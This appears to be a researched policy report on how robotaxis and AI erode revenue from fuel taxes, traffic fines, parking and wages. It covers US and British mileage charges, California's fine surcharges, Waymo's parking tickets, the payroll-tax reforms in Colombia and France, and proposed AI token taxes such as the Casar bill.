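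Representative Sharice Davids of Kansas proposed calculating the fee by dividing the average yearly mileage by the average miles per gallon and multiplying the result by the petrol tax (Davids, 2026, *Amendment Offered by Ms. Davids of Kansas*). For a car that drives 11,700 miles a year at 25 miles per gallon, the fee would be $86, almost exactly what Plug In America says the average petrol car pays. The committee kept the flat $130 fee. The formula would have treated the average electric driver more fairly, but a robotaxi would have paid even less, and the fee would have stayed tied to a tax rate that has not changed since 1993.

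A road usage charge taxes distance instead of fuel, so a car's fuel economy doesn't affect what its driver owes. At 0.83 cents a mile, each car in the table would owe exactly what the petrol SUV pays. The charge is difficult to collect because every car owner has to be billed. If reading one car's mileage and sending a bill cost just $10 a year, that would use up about a tenth of the $97 the average driver owed. Some drivers also dislike the idea of a government device that records where they go, although an odometer reading is enough to charge by distance.

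Robotaxis avoid most of these problems. Abdelhalim argues that they are the ideal place to start, because a handful of companies manage the vehicles and already track and report their mileage. A per-mile tax on robotaxis has been proposed in Washington, D.C. Unlike a yearly fee, a per-mile charge would also give operators a reason to cut empty driving, though 4 cents a mile is a weak reason when a paid trip earns dollars. Cities might charge more, since robotaxis also avoid parking payments worth several times the lost fuel tax.

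The main objection to taxing only robotaxis is that fuel tax revenue is lost because cars are electric, whether or not they have a driver. A company running the same electric cars with human drivers would escape the tax, while the operator of a petrol robotaxi would pay both it and fuel tax. A per-mile charge on all electric fleet vehicles, including delivery vans and taxis with drivers, would be fairer and nearly as easy to collect. It would also raise more, but still far too little to keep the Highway Trust Fund solvent. To do that, the charge would eventually have to cover private cars and rise with inflation.

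### Britain's mileage charge

In its November 2025 budget, the British government announced that from April 2028 drivers would pay 3 pence a mile for electric cars and 1.5 pence for plug-in hybrids. Both rates would rise with consumer prices. The plan excludes vans, buses and lorries.

British fuel duty raises around £24 billion a year. The money goes into general revenue rather than a roads fund, so a fall in receipts leaves a gap in the whole budget. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expects receipts, adjusted for inflation, to fall to about half their present level in the 2030s. British drivers are switching to electric cars faster than Americans, pushed by rules that require these cars to make up a rising share of carmakers' sales each year. Governments have not raised the duty since 2011 and cut it in 2022, so inflation has been eroding its value in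 Britain too.

At the duty rate of 52.95 pence a litre set in 2022, the driver of a petrol car that does 40 miles to the (larger) British gallon pays about 6 pence a mile, twice the new charge. If every petrol car were replaced by an electric one and people drove the same distance, the charge would recover about half the lost duty. The OBR expected the charge to raise £1.1 billion in its first year and £1.9 billion by 2030–31.

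Under the plan as first published, drivers would estimate their mileage for the coming year and pay in advance or in instalments, together with their ordinary vehicle tax. A garage would read the odometer, usually at the annual roadworthiness test (the MOT). Cars less than three years old don't need an MOT, so they would have separate checks. At the end of the year, the driver would pay any shortfall or get a credit for any overpayment. Someone who drives 8,000 miles in a year would owe £240.

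The system needs no tracking device, which avoids the privacy objection, but the government can't tell where a car has been. Drivers would therefore pay for miles they cover in France or Ireland. The charge also can't be higher on a crowded city street than on an empty country road, although a mile driven in the city does other people far more harm. It gives owners a new reason to tamper with odometers. Rural drivers, who have longer journeys and fewer buses, would pay the most.

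Carmakers object that the charge will put buyers off just as the law requires them to sell more electric cars. The OBR's forecast gives them some support. It estimated that the charge would reduce electric car sales by around 440,000 over the forecast period, before counting other measures that would offset part of the loss. The government replies that electric car drivers would still pay half as much tax per mile as petrol drivers.

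The British charge works better for robotaxis than the American fee. A robotaxi that drove 46,700 miles a year would owe about £1,400 if the government taxed it as a private car, nearly six times what a typical household would pay.

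## Traffic fines and parking charges

Cities charge drivers for parking and fine them for breaking the rules. The money pays for local transport, for courts and for state programmes that have little to do with driving. Driverless cars could reduce both kinds of income, since software can keep to a speed limit and an empty robotaxi doesn't have to park. So far, parking fines from robotaxis have risen every year, but cities lose more than that in parking charges the robotaxis don't pay.

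### What cars bring in for cities

National figures for revenue from traffic fines and parking charges are old. In fiscal year 2016, the 25 largest US cities took in nearly $5 billion from cars, or about $129 per resident, according to Governing's *How Driverless Cars Could Be a Big Problem for Cities*. The total covers parking fees and fines, traffic and camera fines, fuel taxes, and vehicle registration and licensing charges.

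San Francisco collected $512 per resident, Washington, D.C. $502 and Chicago $248, while Houston and Jacksonville collected so little that losing it would hardly affect their budgets. Dense cities can charge more for parking, and some also tax parking operators or run traffic cameras. State law also affects revenue. Texas, for example, shares almost no vehicle revenue with its cities.

The large cities took in an average of $8.5 million each from ordinary traffic tickets, which would be about 4 percent of the $5 billion total. Cameras brought in far more in Chicago, New York and Washington, which each reported around $100 million or more.

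Some smaller places depend much more heavily on this money. In census data for fiscal year 2014, Governing found 74 mostly small jurisdictions where parking, fines and court fees supplied more than a tenth of general revenue. Parking provided 30 percent of the budget of Rehoboth Beach, a Delaware resort, and about three quarters of the income of the downtown development authority in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Parking fees paid for nearly a quarter of Austin's transport department. Robert Spillar, its director at the time, worried that this way of funding the department might be obsolete within a dozen years.

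San Francisco issued 1.2 million parking tickets worth almost $119 million in 2024, according to Heise's *Waymo*. That is roughly $140 per resident, although the city won't have collected all of it. Austin took in $6.3 million from traffic tickets in fiscal year 2025, according to Dnistran in *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem*.

### Where the money from a California ticket goes

A driver who fails to stop at a stop sign in California owes $234, although the fine itself is $35. The amounts below come from *Overview of Criminal Fine and Fee System and Notable Related Actions* (2023), a briefing by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget. The information on where the money goes comes mainly from the California State Auditor's *Penalty Assessment Funds* (2018).

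| Charge | Amount | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Base fine | $35 | Mostly the city and county where the offence happened |
| State penalty | $40 | $28 to state programmes such as victim compensation and police training, $12 to the county |
| County penalty | $28 | Funds chosen by the county's elected supervisors |
| Court construction penalty | $20 | Court buildings |
| Two DNA penalties | $20 | DNA identification funds, $17 state and $3 county |
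| Emergency medical penalty | $8 | The county's emergency medical fund |
| State surcharge | $7 | The state's general revenue |
| Court operations charge | $40 | Trial courts |
| Conviction charge | $35 | Court buildings |
| Night court charge | $1 | The court |

Of the $234, the courts get about $96, the county and city $86, and other state funds $52. Amador Superior Court's *Where Does All The Money Go?* shows a city getting 74 percent of the base fine, which would be about $26.

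The total follows from a short calculation:

1. Round the base fine up to the next $10, so that $35 becomes $40, or four units.
2. Add $29 for each unit, which is $116.
3. Add 20 percent of the base fine, which is $7.
4. Add flat charges of $76.

Adding the $35 fine brings the total to $234. For a $100 red-light fine, the same calculation gives $486, the bill one driver received in 2025, according to CBS News' *How California quietly adds hundreds in hidden fees*.

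Legislators added these charges over three decades. With a base fine of $35, the ticket would have cost $75 in 1980, $130 in 2002 and $237 in 2010. It is slightly cheaper now because a $4 charge for air ambulances expired in 2023.

Many of these services receive money from traffic fines but would be needed even without traffic offences. If everyone stopped at stop signs, courts would have fewer cases to hear but would still need buildings, and crime victims would still need compensation. Until 2017, a legal formula sent about 9 cents of each stop-sign ticket to a fish and game fund. Since then, the legislature has used its annual budget to set the amounts for programmes paid from the state penalty.

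Fines and fees from all criminal cases, most of which are traffic cases, brought in about $1.5 billion in 2018–19. Roughly half went to the state and 42 percent to local governments, and the rest covered the cost of collecting overdue payments. Counties often put their share towards the roughly $660 million a year they must pay the state for running trial courts.

This revenue has fallen steadily since 2010–11, long before robotaxis could have affected it, as fewer criminal cases reached the courts and many drivers could not afford to pay. California has covered some of the losses from general revenue, told its police training commission to spend less, and temporarily halted some court construction. The reserves of the main court building fund are on course to fall from $149 million in mid-2024 to $52 million in mid-2027, according to the *Summary of Fund Condition Statements* in the California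 Governor's Budget. Driverless cars would add to the existing shortage.

### Robotaxis and parking tickets

Parking tickets for driverless cars have so far risen in San Francisco, contrary to the usual prediction that these cars will end fine income because they obey the rules. Waymo's cars got 589 parking tickets there in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 total $957,008, or about $115 a ticket.

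Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) links the increase in tickets to the growth of Waymo's fleet, but tickets per car have also risen, from about two a year to about six. This comparison is rough because it uses about 300 cars in San Francisco for 2024 and more than 1,200 across the whole Bay Area for now. The true rise in the city is probably larger, since some of the newer cars operate elsewhere in the region.

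Waymo's fines in San Francisco amount to about $620,000 a year, half a percent of the value of the city's parking tickets in 2024. If the local fleet grew fivefold, as Waymo plans for its fleet as a whole, and kept getting tickets at the same rate, the fines would come to about $4.3 million a year, or 3.6 percent.

The rate may not last, because many of the violations are the same mistake repeated. In *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, Maxwell (2026) reports that 2,038 of the tickets were for stopping in spaces meant for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. One stretch of North Point Street, near the Pier 39 tourist area, accounted for 577. Waymo could steer its whole fleet away from that kerb with one change to its software or maps, whereas thousands of human drivers would each have to learn to avoid it.

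Waymo has received 83 parking citations totaling $9,325 in Austin since 2024, 64 of them for tow-away zones, according to The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*. The city collects about the same amount from traffic tickets every thirteen hours.

### A notice instead of a fine

Until July 2026, police in California could not ticket a driverless car for speeding or running a red light. State law required them to give such tickets to a licensed person, as a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 report from the Los Angeles Times. In San Bruno, officers saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Driverless cars could already get parking tickets, because those go to the vehicle's owner.

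Since 1 July, an officer has been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thinks the car put people in danger. The DMV then investigates and can restrict or suspend the company's permit, but the company doesn't pay a fine.

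The bill behind the rule, Assembly Bill 1777, would originally have let police ticket the companies. Assemblymember Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, replaced tickets with notices in August 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Ting thought billion-dollar companies would treat tickets as a cost of doing business. The Judicial Council, which runs the state's courts, also objected that courts punish drivers by suspending licences and collect unpaid fines by taking wages, neither of which clearly works on a manufacturer.

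The Judicial Council's point about collection is weak, since Waymo already pays its San Francisco parking tickets through a city programme for fleets. Arizona and Texas also let police ticket robotaxis for traffic violations (Jalopnik, *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*). Ting's argument about safety is stronger, because a $486 ticket means little to Waymo but a permit restriction can stop it from operating. On 10 November 2026 a video showed a Waymo car speeding past traffic on a San Francisco freeway and apparently trying to pass highway patrol cars. A week later the DMV banned the company's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

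The ban may well make the roads safer, but it brings in no money for the courts or the victim fund. Those services and others share $234 when a human driver gets a ticket for running a stop sign, but they get nothing when a robotaxi runs one. The loss is still small. Even 10,000 such violations a year would mean $2.3 million in lost charges, less than 0.2% of what California distributed in 2018–19. But the loss would grow with the number of driverless cars, however well they drove.

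### The parking that robotaxis don't pay for

Abdelhalim, the MIT researcher who estimated Waymo's missing fuel tax, used the same Eno Center for Transportation article to estimate what Waymo would pay to park between trips. In 2025 its cars in California spent 3.5 million hours between dropping off one passenger and picking up the next, and public records suggest none of that time was in designated parking spaces. Parking for that long at typical prices in downtown San Francisco and Los Angeles would have cost $17 million to $27 million, or about $4.90 to $7.70 an hour.

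This is better read as the value of the street space than as money cities lost. A taxi driver waiting for the next fare doesn't usually pay for a downtown garage either, and private garages would have received some of the payments. If Waymo had to pay to wait, it would probably send its cars somewhere cheaper.

Abdelhalim's estimate also leaves out the cars that passengers would otherwise have driven and parked. The average gap between trips was 18 minutes, so 3.5 million hours is equivalent to about 11.7 million trips. If one trip in ten replaced a private car that would have parked for two hours at $5 an hour, drivers paid about $11.7 million less for parking. If one in three did, they paid about $39 million less. Nobody has measured the share, but either figure is far larger than Waymo's parking fines.

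The long-run effect depends on who owns the cars. If people replace their own cars with shared robotaxis, income from parking and registration fees will fall. If they buy driverless cars instead, they may drive more, and some will still pay to park. Lois Scott, a former chief financial officer of Chicago, told Governing that cities would lose an average of 10 to 15 percent of their operating revenue once driverless cars were widespread. That seems too high for cities like Houston, but Rehoboth Beach could lose more than that.

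One alternative is to charge every vehicle for the time it spends at the kerb. *We Must Price and Manage The Curb*, an opinion article by Jordan Justus and Gabe Klein in Streetsblog USA, proposes using cameras on poles to recognise vehicles and bill them automatically, whether or not they have a driver. It also claims that nothing else would work across a whole city, but Justus runs a company that sells this technology, so that claim needs some caution.

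The proposal suits the legal position of many cities, because a kerb charge on all vehicles might avoid state bans on local rules for driverless ones. Florida and Texas bar local governments from regulating robotaxis, and California regulates them at state level, according to NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport officials. Cities generally have no robotaxi fees to pay for the staff who deal with the cars, so they use general revenue.

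Better enforcement also means fewer fines. After Sacramento's airport began monitoring one terminal's kerb with cameras, the share of vehicles that stayed too long fell from 40 to 11 percent, according to Justus and Klein. A city that did the same would have to raise its kerb revenue by charging for legal stops. It would also need to charge robotaxis for driving empty, or they could avoid the kerb charge by circling the block.

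### What driverless cars could save

Governing expects savings on enforcement and administration to make up for much of the lost revenue from traffic tickets. This is plausible for cities, which pay the officers who write the tickets and, in states like California, keep only a small part of the money. The savings would not help state funds that depend on surcharges, such as the DNA identification fund, which would lose $17 for each ticket no longer written.

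Land freed from parking could be worth more than the parking fees. Owners could replace garages with homes or shops, which would generate more property tax, and one development in downtown Los Angeles has a garage that can be converted. But a garage takes years to redevelop, and the tax usually goes into a city's general revenue. A transport department that depends on parking fees would lose money first and might never receive any of the added tax.

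Fewer crashes would save governments money too. Brookings' *Autonomous vehicles will have tremendous impacts on government revenue*, written about a decade ago, estimates savings of $10 billion a year if driverless cars prevented every crash. Federal agencies pay more than half of these costs, so states and local governments would save about $4.3 billion. California has about an eighth of the country's population, so its share might be around $500 million, a third of what the state's fines and fees brought in during 2018–19. Inflation has raised the potential savings since then, but driverless cars are unlikely to prevent every crash.

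### The case against paying for services with fines

A government that needs the money from fines has a reason to keep catching offenders. Governing notes that many tiny towns still rely heavily on traffic tickets, and some are notorious speed traps. Missouri's legislature responded by limiting fines and court charges to 20 percent of a local government's general operating revenue. A town with $2 million in general operating revenue can still depend on fines for $400,000 of it, but it would lose no more than that if drivers, or their software, stopped breaking the rules.

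Fines are also hardest on people with little money. A cleaner and a surgeon owe the same $234 for a ticket, but the cleaner is more likely to miss the payment. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Penalty Assessment Funds* argues that this hurts the programmes as well as the drivers, because the programmes lose money when poorer people can't pay.

The Legislative Analyst's Office objects that more than 200 sections of California law direct the revenue to over 50 state funds and many local ones, regardless of what each programme needs. It recommends putting nearly all of the revenue into the state's general fund and letting legislators decide each year what to spend on each programme. Officials also make mistakes in dividing the money. An audit by the California State Controller's Office (2026) found that San Mateo County's probation department had distributed money from red-light tickets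 incorrectly.

The main drawback is that programmes such as victim compensation would lose their protected income, which matters most when the state has a deficit. But that protection is worth less each year because the income keeps falling and the state already has to top it up.

The State Auditor made a similar recommendation in 2018, and the legislature had not acted on it by January 2026, according to the auditor's *Report 2017-126 Recommendation Responses*. Brandon Greene of the Western Center on Law and Poverty told CBS News that lawmakers would rather keep struggling to collect fines than risk upsetting voters with new taxes. Lawmakers have made smaller changes. In 2022 they cut the maximum penalty for late payment from $300 to $100 and moved the proceeds to the general fund, which cost the state $67 million a year to replace the courts' lost revenue. Letting people apply online to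 have fines reduced was expected to cost another $28.4 million a year. Replacing all the fines and fees California distributed in 2018–19 would cost nearly sixteen times as much as those two changes combined.

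## France and Colombia: two countries that moved social funding off wages

Unlike California with its traffic fines, Colombia and France replaced part of an earmarked tax while it was still raising plenty of money. Both cut charges on wages and made up the money from a broader tax, Colombia in a single law and France in steps over 27 years. Colombia wanted more people in registered jobs, and France wanted pensioners and investors to share the cost of social security with workers. Neither country made the change because of AI.

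### What Colombia changed

In 2012 Colombian employers paid social charges of 29.5 percent on top of each wage: 12 percent for pensions, 8.5 percent for health insurance, 4 percent for funds that pay family subsidies, 3 percent for the child welfare agency ICBF, and 2 percent for SENA, the public training agency. *The Impact of Lowering the Payroll Tax on Informality in Colombia* (Fernández and Villar, 2017) reports that 56 percent of workers in the 13 main metropolitan areas were informal, meaning they did not pay into the health and pension systems. Many economists blamed the charges for this informality.

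In December 2012, after two months of debate, Colombia's Congress passed Law 1607, which cut the charges by 13.5 points to 16 percent. Employers stopped paying for SENA and ICBF in May 2013 and for health in January 2014. The cut covered only employees earning less than ten times the minimum wage, at firms with at least two workers. Public bodies and non-profit organisations did not qualify. Workers' own contributions and benefits stayed the same.

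The replacement was a 9 percent tax on company profits known as CREE (the Spanish initials of "income tax for equity"). Congress also cut the ordinary company income tax from 33 to 25 percent, so the combined rate rose by only one point. But CREE allowed fewer exemptions, so some companies' taxes on profits rose by much more. The calculation below uses two invented firms. It assumes that CREE allowed none of the old exemptions, and it ignores the tax on the payroll savings.

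| Million pesos a year | Firm with many workers | Firm with few workers and large exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 300 | 20 |
| Profit | 100 | 100 |
| Profit exempt from ordinary income tax | 0 | 60 |
| Payroll charges saved | 40.5 | 2.7 |
| Profit tax before | 33 | 13.2 |
| Profit tax after | 34 | 19 |
| Overall change | 39.5 better off | 3.1 worse off |

Large companies probably paid for most of the increase. *Switching from Payroll Taxes to Corporate Income Taxes*, by Bernal, Eslava and colleagues, shows that before the reform, industries with larger firms tended to pay a lower share of their profits in tax because they claimed more exemptions. The researchers did not have access to individual firms' tax returns, so this is an inference from industry averages.

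According to Colombia Reports, an English-language news site, some politicians opposed CREE, calling it a ruse to raise employees' income taxes while giving employers a tax break.

### Whether CREE raised enough

The law reserved eight of CREE's nine points for the services that had lost their payroll funding. Health received 4.4 points, ICBF 2.2 and SENA 1.4, according to the health ministry bulletin *Cifras financieras del sector salud* (Lagos Santamaría and Cabrera Romero, 2015). If Congress had kept the proportions of the old charges, health would have received about 5 points, so ICBF and SENA together got slightly more than their old share. The ninth point was meant to be temporary, and part of it paid for health cover for poorer Colombians.

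Health insurance still came out ahead in the first full year.

| Health insurance income, in 2014 pesos | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from wages | 18.1 trillion | 14.7 trillion |
| CREE | None | 5.5 trillion |
| Total | 18.1 trillion | 20.2 trillion |

The total rose by almost 12 percent after inflation, compared with 5 to 8 percent in each of the three previous years. Some economists had feared a worse result. In *El sistema contributivo de salud y sus recursos*, Castellanos Sánchez had forecast a shortfall of about 0.13 percent of GDP in 2014 if the reform created no formal jobs.

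The government as a whole did less well, because most of CREE's money was not new. Eight of its nine points had been part of the ordinary income tax, which paid for general spending. One point of either profit tax raised about 1.6 trillion pesos in 2015, while the payroll cut cost about 6.8 trillion, according to Morales and Medina's *Assessing the Effect of Payroll Taxes on Formal Employment* (2016), a working paper from Colombia's central bank. The one new point therefore covered roughly a quarter of the cost, and most of the rest came out of general revenue. Morales and Medina estimate the government's net loss at 0.2 to 0.5 percent of GDP. The government had designed the reform to lose no revenue, but it was expected to lose some after Congress changed it, according to Oxford Business Group's *A streamlined levy*.

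Extra employment and higher pay recovered little of the lost payroll revenue. Bernal and colleagues put the share at about 11 percent, but this looks too high. They count a 7 percent larger payroll as making up for 7 of the 13.5 points cut, although employers owe only the remaining 16 percent on the added wages. With that corrected, their method gives about 2 percent.

A 2013 decree, published by the civil service department Función Pública, let the treasury advance money for the three services when CREE receipts were late, and provided for national budget money to honour the law's funding guarantee. If CREE raised more than forecast, the surplus went into a reserve for the same services, under an article reproduced in DMS Jurídica's *Decreto 2222 de 2013* (2013). In May 2014 the Constitutional Court upheld the exemption for employers, reasoning that the payroll contributions to SENA and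 ICBF kept their nature and purpose, according to Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 19* (2014).

### Two estimates of the effect on jobs and pay

The number of people paying into social security rose from 5.8 million in January 2012 to 7.8 million in January of a later year, according to an official quoted by Colombia Reports. The economy was growing throughout, so the reform can't explain the whole increase. The two main evaluations attribute far fewer jobs to it. Both use the PILA, the monthly record of every formal worker's wage and contributions, but they compare different firms.

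Bernal and colleagues compared ordinary private firms with schools and training providers, most of which are registered as non-profits and so were not covered by the reform. They measured how employment and average pay changed in each group between 2011–12 and the first five months of 2014, and attributed the difference between the two changes to the reform. They left out 2013, when only part of the reform was in force.

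Morales and Medina instead used the size of each firm's saving. Their data cover 2009 to 2014 and include more than 7.5 million monthly observations of firms. A firm that hires more people automatically saves more in payroll tax, so comparing savings with jobs directly would exaggerate the effect. They therefore predicted each firm's saving from the savings of firms of similar size, pay and location in other industries.

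| | Bernal and colleagues | Morales and Medina |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.3% more in the average firm | About 214,000 more, or 3.4% |
| Average pay | 2.7% higher in the average firm | 0.12% higher overall |
| Where the jobs appeared | Only in firms with fewer than 50 workers | About 60% in firms with more than 500 workers |

The two studies reach different conclusions about who benefited. Bernal and colleagues find no significant gain in jobs at medium and large firms, which employed 72 percent of the workers in their data, and suspect that higher profit taxes cancelled out the payroll cut there. Both studies' comparisons have weaknesses. Schools hire on an eleven-month cycle and may not react to costs as a shop or factory does. When Bernal and colleagues matched firms on their month-by-month history before the reform, the effect on jobs fell close to zero, while the effect on pay remained.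 Morales and Medina's method is vulnerable to regional booms, which could raise both a firm's hiring and the savings of its neighbours in other industries.

Bernal and colleagues also report 145,000 new jobs, but they appear to have counted the same jobs five times. Their results imply that employment was about 29,000 higher in each of the five months than it would have been without the reform, and they multiplied that by five. An increase of 29,000 jobs would be only about 1 percent of employment in their data.

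Morales and Medina expect the gain to reach about 600,000 jobs in the long run. They extrapolated this figure because their data include only one year of the full reform, and they assumed that most of each year's gain carries over into the next.

The clearest gain may have been in the number of registered workers. Fernández and Villar used household surveys to compare workers covered by the reform with similar workers outside it. They estimate that the reform cut informality among covered workers by 4.8 percentage points between 2012 and 2014, about half of the fall in the overall rate. The effect was largest for men with only primary schooling. Some of these workers may have moved from unregistered to registered work without adding to total employment, but they began paying social contributions.

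These results also suggest that payroll taxes have a modest effect on hiring. A cut of 13.5 percentage points, far larger than any increase American trust funds are likely to need soon, changed formal employment by perhaps 1 to 4 percent. On this evidence, a higher payroll tax would probably encourage little automation.

### What became of CREE

CREE lasted four years. *Fiscalité et investissement en Colombie*, a working paper linked to the OECD's 2014 survey of the country, found that CREE and other taxes together placed a very high effective tax burden on companies, which would probably deter investment and encourage evasion. Companies also had to calculate two taxes on much the same profits. International Tax Review's *Colombia* supported a proposal to merge them, arguing that having both had complicated the system without a valid reason.

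Falling oil prices then damaged the public finances, and Congress passed a new tax law in 2016. The law abolished CREE and raised the sales tax, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Congress kept the exemption from payroll charges for workers earning under ten minimum wages and reserved nine percentage points of the ordinary company income tax, mostly for the same three services.

Employers outside the exemption still pay the old payroll charges. ICBF (2026) lists both the 3 percent payroll contribution and transfers from the national budget among its income.

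### France's levy on nearly all income

France built its social security system on wage contributions after the Second World War and has kept most of them. In 2013 its combined payroll taxes were 38.5 percent, the highest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries where the average was 22.6 percent, according to Bernal and colleagues. By then France had spent two decades moving part of the cost of social security to another tax.

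That tax is the general social contribution, or CSG, its French initials. It applies to wages, pensions, unemployment benefits, rents, dividends, interest and gambling winnings. People on low pensions or benefits pay a lower rate or are exempt. Prime Minister Michel Rocard's government introduced it in the budget for 1991 and survived a no-confidence vote over it by five votes. Later governments of the left and the right raised it.

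| Year | CSG rate on wages | What workers stopped paying in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.1% | A small part of their pension contribution |
| 1993 | 2.4% | Nothing |
| 1997 | 3.4% | 1.3 points of their health contribution |
| 1998 | 7.5% | 4.75 points of their health contribution |
| 2018 | 9.2% | The last 0.75 points for health and 2.4 points for unemployment insurance |

In the last three steps, workers' contributions fell by more than the CSG rose, so their take-home pay went up. The 2018 change gave an employee earning €2,000 a month before deductions about €30 more a month, because contributions fell by €63 and the CSG, which applies to 98.25 percent of most wages, rose by about €33. The exchange did not include employers' contributions, which are much larger.

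The CSG now raises roughly €150 billion a year, about a fifth of the income of the main social security schemes. Contributions on wages still supply about half. About two thirds of CSG revenue also comes from earnings. If total earnings fell by a tenth and nothing else changed, CSG revenue would fall by around €10 billion, or 7 percent. The tax would recover some of that if the lost wages went to shareholders as dividends, but none if companies kept them as profits.

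Some unions opposed the CSG from the start, partly because they help run social insurance and saw wage contributions as the source of workers' rights to it. Roosevelt had made a similar argument for American payroll taxes. Replacing workers' unemployment contributions with the CSG in 2018 weakened the unions' claim to decide how generous unemployment benefits should be.

### The protests of 2018

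President Emmanuel Macron's government increased the CSG on pensions from 6.6 to 8.3 percent in January 2018, which paid for part of the workers' raise. When the CSG on pensions went up in 1998, pensioners stopped paying a health contribution in return. In 2018 they had no contribution to drop, because retired people don't pay for unemployment insurance. The increase applied to about 60 percent of pensioners, starting at around €1,200 a month for a single person over 65. Someone with a pension of €1,600 lost about €27 a month.

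The government argued that older people should help make work pay, and that a planned cut in housing tax would compensate many of them. Pensioners' unions disagreed and protested in cities across France in March.

A separate tax on fuel set off much larger protests that autumn. The government had been raising fuel duty every year through a charge on carbon, and planned to add about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel and 2.9 cents to a litre of petrol in January 2019. The proceeds went mainly to general spending, and people in rural areas and small towns had few alternatives to driving. The interior ministry counted about 280,000 people blocking roads and roundabouts on 17 November, wearing the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry. Their demands soon grew to include wages, pensions and the cost of living.

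The government suspended the fuel tax rise on 4 December and abandoned it the next day. On 10 December Macron cancelled the CSG increase for pensioners with less than €2,000 a month. Parliament passed the change before the end of the year, restoring the 6.6 percent rate for them and keeping 8.3 percent for pensioners with higher incomes.

The concession to pensioners cost about €1.5 billion a year, compared with the more than €20 billion that the CSG increase had been expected to raise. Workers still paid the new 9.2 percent rate and kept their lower contributions, so the swap of one tax for the other survived. The government dropped the parts that had only raised people's taxes, and the carbon charge has not risen since.

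### What the two swaps can't test

Both governments got their new tax passed by pairing it with a tax cut. Colombian employers saved 13.5 percent of most wages, and French employees' take-home pay rose. Opposition from those who lost out was easier to overcome in Colombia, where they were mostly companies that previously had exemptions, than in France, where they were millions of pensioners who vote.

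Colombia's law took full effect within about a year of passing. This was possible because the rest of the budget absorbed much of the cost and the guarantee protected the services. France made smaller changes over a much longer period, which let each government see how the previous step had worked, but this slower approach has left more of the burden on wages.

France and Colombia both moved social funding off wages while there were still wages to tax. Colombia's payroll contributions for health were growing by at least 5 percent a year after inflation when Congress cut them, so the government chose how much revenue to give up and when. If AI removed wages first, the revenue would disappear without any change in the law, and the government would have no payroll tax cut to offer in exchange for a new tax. If Colombia's taxable wages had fallen by a fifth before the reform, the charges it later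 abolished would have brought in about 1.4 trillion pesos less a year. Replacing that revenue would have meant raising the profit tax by almost one percentage point.

The French protests are the closest thing to a test of that situation. In 2018, pensioners had to pay more without a matching cut in social contributions, as most taxpayers would if wages had already fallen. The government reversed the increase for most pensioners within a year.

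## Taxing AI use directly: token taxes

Colombia and France replaced taxes on wages with taxes on profits and on nearly all kinds of income. Some American politicians and technology executives would rather tax the AI that does the work. Many of their proposals are versions of a token tax, named after the units in which AI companies meter use of their models.

### What governments could tax

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A company that builds AI into its own software usually pays the provider per million tokens, both for the text it sends and for the text it gets back. People who use chatbots mostly pay a monthly subscription or nothing, although the provider still processes tokens for them.

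A government could tax the number of tokens, the money customers spend on them, or all the revenue a provider earns from AI. A tax on the number of tokens would charge a fixed sum for each one regardless of its price, as the American fuel tax does for each gallon. A tax on spending would take a percentage of the bill, like a sales tax, so it would raise less per token when prices fall. A tax on revenue would also be a percentage, but it would cover subscriptions and other services that providers don't sell by the token.

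In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favour a token tax charged as a percentage of the bill. At a rate of 10 percent, a provider that charged $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud company whose computers run the model would calculate and report the tax. Providers might pass the cost on to their customers, as importers do with tariffs.

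### The Casar bill

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026. It would tax companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, sell access to them or modify them. Each year a company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation:

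1. 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processed.
2. 3 percent of what customers paid for its AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with affiliated companies.

A company that sells all its tokens at the market price would pay 3 percent of its revenue. A company whose tokens are worth more than one and a half times what customers pay for them would instead pay 2 percent of the tokens' value. Suppose a company processes $120 million worth of tokens but gives most of them away in a free chatbot and earns only $20 million. It would owe $2.4 million on the tokens instead of $600,000 on its revenue.

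Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent, as measured by U-4, which, unlike the usual rate, includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency.

Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no seller to tax. In that case, the company using the model would pay only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office.

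All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, inspired by the New Deal agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, colleges, unions and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health cover and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could pay for training instead. Social Security and Medicare would get none of the money directly, but they would receive payroll tax on the wages of the people hired.

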